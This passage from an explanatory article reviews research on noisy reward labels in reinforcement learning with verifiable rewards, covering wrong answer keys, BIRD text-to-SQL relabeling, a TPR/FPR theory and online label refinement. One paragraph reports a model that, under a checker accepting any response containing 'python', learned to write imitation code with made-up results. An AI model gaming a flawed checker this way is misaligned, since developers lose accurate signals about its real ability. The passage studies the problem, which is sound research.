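"Destructive" is a strong word for this, since the model still solved more problems on its first attempt than before training. But when each model had several attempts per problem, the untrained model solved more, by up to 6.1 points. The wrong labels were the model's own frequent mistakes, so training mostly made it more confident in answers it already gave. It matched these labels easily, and its average reward was 149% higher than with correct labels.

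Random labels did even worse, leaving the model 6.7 to 27.8 points below where it started. Coin-flip rewards, which produced gains, are a different kind of noise because they reward about half of the responses. When the key is a random number, such as an integer between 1 and 1,000, usually no response matches it, and one that matches by luck gets the advantage of +3.9 calculated above.

Zhu and Kang also tested five methods meant to improve on GRPO, with half the labels wrong. Some discard groups with equal rewards, some change the clipping, and one, called PGFC, corrects the rewards for a known error rate. None gained more than 2 points over plain GRPO on every benchmark, and all scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below plain GRPO trained on correct labels. PGFC failed even though the researchers gave it the true error rate.

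### Relabeling 600 database tasks

Those errors were artificial. To test real ones, Zhu and Kang used BIRD, a set of tasks in which a model turns a question into a query in SQL, a language for searching databases. They took 600 random tasks from its training set. One researcher proposed corrections to each flawed task until a second researcher approved one. They corrected 372 tasks, or 62%.

They then trained five models on the original tasks and on the corrected ones, with 16 responses per question and ten passes through the data. The models ranged from 32 billion to 685 billion parameters and included DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 3.3 70B. A query earned a reward of 1 if it returned the same result as the reference query. They tested the models on a separate set of 498 BIRD questions, 161 of which the company Arcwise had corrected.

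All five models did 5.7 to 12.1 points worse with the original labels. PGFC didn't help consistently here either, and models trained with it scored 5.1 to 16.3 points lower than those trained on the corrected tasks.

This is the most direct evidence that relabeling training data can help, and the true gap may be larger. Jin, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, audited the same 498 test questions and found flaws in 263, 102 more than Arcwise had corrected. The uncorrected questions probably favor models trained on the original labels, since BIRD's annotators tended to repeat the same mistakes.

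The experiment does not show that relabeling is better than dropping. Zhu and Kang did not train a model on just the 228 tasks that needed no correction, so part of the benefit could have come from removing bad labels rather than correcting them.

It also doesn't show how much harm ambiguity alone causes, because the 372 corrections were not sorted by type. The best guide is the audit by Jin and colleagues, though it covers test questions, not the training tasks.

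| Flaw | Questions affected | Share of the 263 |
|---|---|---|
| Query misreads the data or its structure | 152 | 58% |
| Ambiguous question | 78 | 30% |
| Query does not match the question's logic | 77 | 29% |
| Wrong domain knowledge | 28 | 11% |

If the training tasks were similar, about 110 of the 372 involved ambiguity. Ambiguity would have been the only flaw in fewer of them, because one question can have several. For example, another BIRD question asks which driver had the slowest third lap in the French Grand Prix. It doesn't specify the year or whether to return the driver's name or ID number. The reference query also sorts lap times as text, which can put them in the wrong order. The corrected version asks about every year, requests the ID and fixes the sorting. The 5.7 to 12.1 points are therefore mainly evidence about wrong answer keys.

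### When noise slows learning and when it reverses it

*Rate or Fate?* asks how much error RLVR can tolerate. It uses two rates: the true positive rate (TPR), which is the share of correct responses that earn the reward, and the false positive rate (FPR), the share of incorrect responses that earn it. The difference between them is

J = TPR − FPR

On average, a correct response earns TPR and an incorrect one earns FPR. Subtracting the group mean removes whatever the two have in common, so the average advantage of a correct response exceeds that of an incorrect one by J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If p is the model's chance of giving a wrong answer, the simplest version of the theory predicts that p changes at the rate

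−η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

where η (eta) is the size of the training steps. Everything here except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. When J is above zero, wrong answers become rarer, and at J = 0.5 training takes roughly twice as long as with a perfect checker. At zero the model drifts, and below zero it learns to be wrong.

Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 problems for two passes, reversing the checker's verdicts at random. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of a set of Python programming problems.

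| Correct responses rewarded | Incorrect responses rewarded | J | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 90% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The model improved at every positive J and collapsed at J = −0.1. Rad and colleagues summarize this as noise affecting the "rate, not fate" of learning. However, the noisy runs had not caught up by the end of training, and the paper leaves open whether they would have. At the same J, rewarding wrong answers did slightly more harm than rejecting correct ones.

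Other experiments also found considerable tolerance of random errors. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on programming tasks. Its scores were within 1 point of clean training at noise rates up to 20%, and within about 2 points at 30%, though they caution that the margins of error allow larger losses. Tolerance varies by model. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72% on MATH-500 with the rewards for 40% of questions reversed, while Llama 3.1 8B collapsed with 30% reversed.

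### Errors that depend on the question

The theory assumes that each verdict is wrong by chance, independently of the question and the response. A wrong key breaks this assumption because it misgrades the same answers every time. Suppose 30% of the training questions have wrong keys, and 40% of the model's incorrect responses to those questions match them. If the model is equally accurate on all the questions, overall TPR is 0.70, FPR is 0.12 and J is 0.58, so the theory predicts that learning will be slower but still succeed.

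But that average combines questions where J is 1 with questions where it is −0.4. On the 30% with wrong keys, correct responses never get the reward and some incorrect ones always do, so each pass through the data pushes the model further toward the key's wrong answer. Longer training can average out random errors, but it reinforces errors that repeat on every pass. Training on the questions with correct keys may offset some of the damage.

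Ambiguity is less harmful by the same measure. If half of the valid responses give the listed answer and no wrong answer matches the key, J is 0.5, and wrong answers still become rarer. But the model also stops giving the other valid answer. That may not matter when the two are interchangeable, but it does when the model carries the choice over to new questions, for instance by always returning a driver's ID when most users want a name.

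Experiments with predictable errors are consistent with this. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 with a deliberately flawed checker. When the checker rejected correct answers written in a certain format, the model learned to avoid that format and eventually did about as well as with a perfect checker. An incomplete answer key also rejects some correct answers, but the researchers did not test one.

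Wrongly accepting answers was more dangerous. When the checker accepted any response containing the word "python", the model began writing imitation code with made-up results, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% after clean training. In another run, the checker accepted answers that were close to correct. By about step 50, the checker was accepting almost everything, so the model had little to learn from and its accuracy leveled off lower than with clean training. Developers could cause the same problem if they make a key too generous when allowing for ambiguity.

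In these experiments, the initial error rate did not predict the outcome. A rare error can do great damage if the model learns to trigger it. Gupta and Joshi reach the same conclusion in their survey, which reconciles many of the studies that describe RLVR as robust with those that describe it as fragile. But rejecting correct answers can still do harm in practice. In one study they cite, a model scored 51.8 with the checker's usual false rejections and 54.5 when the researchers corrected them. Most such rejections come from checkers that mishandle format or notation, not from ambiguous questions.

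### Correcting keys during training

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, try to correct wrong keys during training. They call a wrong key "active" if the model sometimes gives the answer it contains, because the model is then rewarded for a mistake. If the model never gives that answer, the key is "inactive", and every reward is 0, which wastes computing time but teaches the model nothing false.

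Online Label Refinement (OLR) relies on a pattern observed early in training. As a model learns from correctly labeled questions, its most common answer to mislabeled ones also becomes more accurate, until the wrong keys start to impede learning. After an initial phase, OLR therefore replaces a question's key with the model's current most common answer if that answer has also ranked first most often in the past. The share of responses giving the top answer must also have been rising.

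The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics problems. Before training, it averaged 24.8% on six mathematics benchmarks. The table shows its average afterwards.

| Wrong keys | Inactive, GRPO | Inactive, with OLR | Active, GRPO | Active, with OLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 44.9% | 38.2% | 44.0% |
| 30% | 38.7% | 44.4% | 37.0% | 38.7% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 44.9% | 35.5% | 41.9% |
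| 70% | 36.8% | 38.9% | 35.0% | 37.2% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 25.1% |

OLR raised the average by 3.6 points with inactive keys and 3.9 with active ones. On three benchmarks outside mathematics, the gains were 3.3 and 4.6 points, respectively. The gains are uneven. With active keys, for example, OLR did better at 50% noise than at 30%, so small differences in the table probably mean little.

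With plain GRPO and 90% inactive keys, the model in effect trained on only 80 sound problems, yet it still gained more than 11 points. With 90% active keys, it ended up worse than it began, and OLR brought it back only to about its starting level. A wrong key that the model never matches therefore does little more harm than dropping the question would, while one that it sometimes matches can undo the benefit of the sound questions.

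However, automatically dropping suspicious questions can make results worse. Yang and colleagues tried an older technique that keeps the examples with the smallest training loss, on the assumption that these have the cleanest labels. With 50% active keys, it cut the average from 35.5% to 18.1%. In RLVR, a small loss often means that every response to a question was right or every response was wrong, so the technique kept the questions the model could learn least from.

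OLR can correct a key only if the model comes to favor the right answer. In the experiment with 50% active keys, the majority answer was right for more than 90% of the questions that met both conditions, but these were mathematics problems with a single answer. On an ambiguous question, the most common answer only reflects the reading the model already prefers. If the model gave the 1987 date for *The Simpsons* more and more often, OLR would eventually replace the 1989 key, and the model would no longer earn credit for answering 1989.
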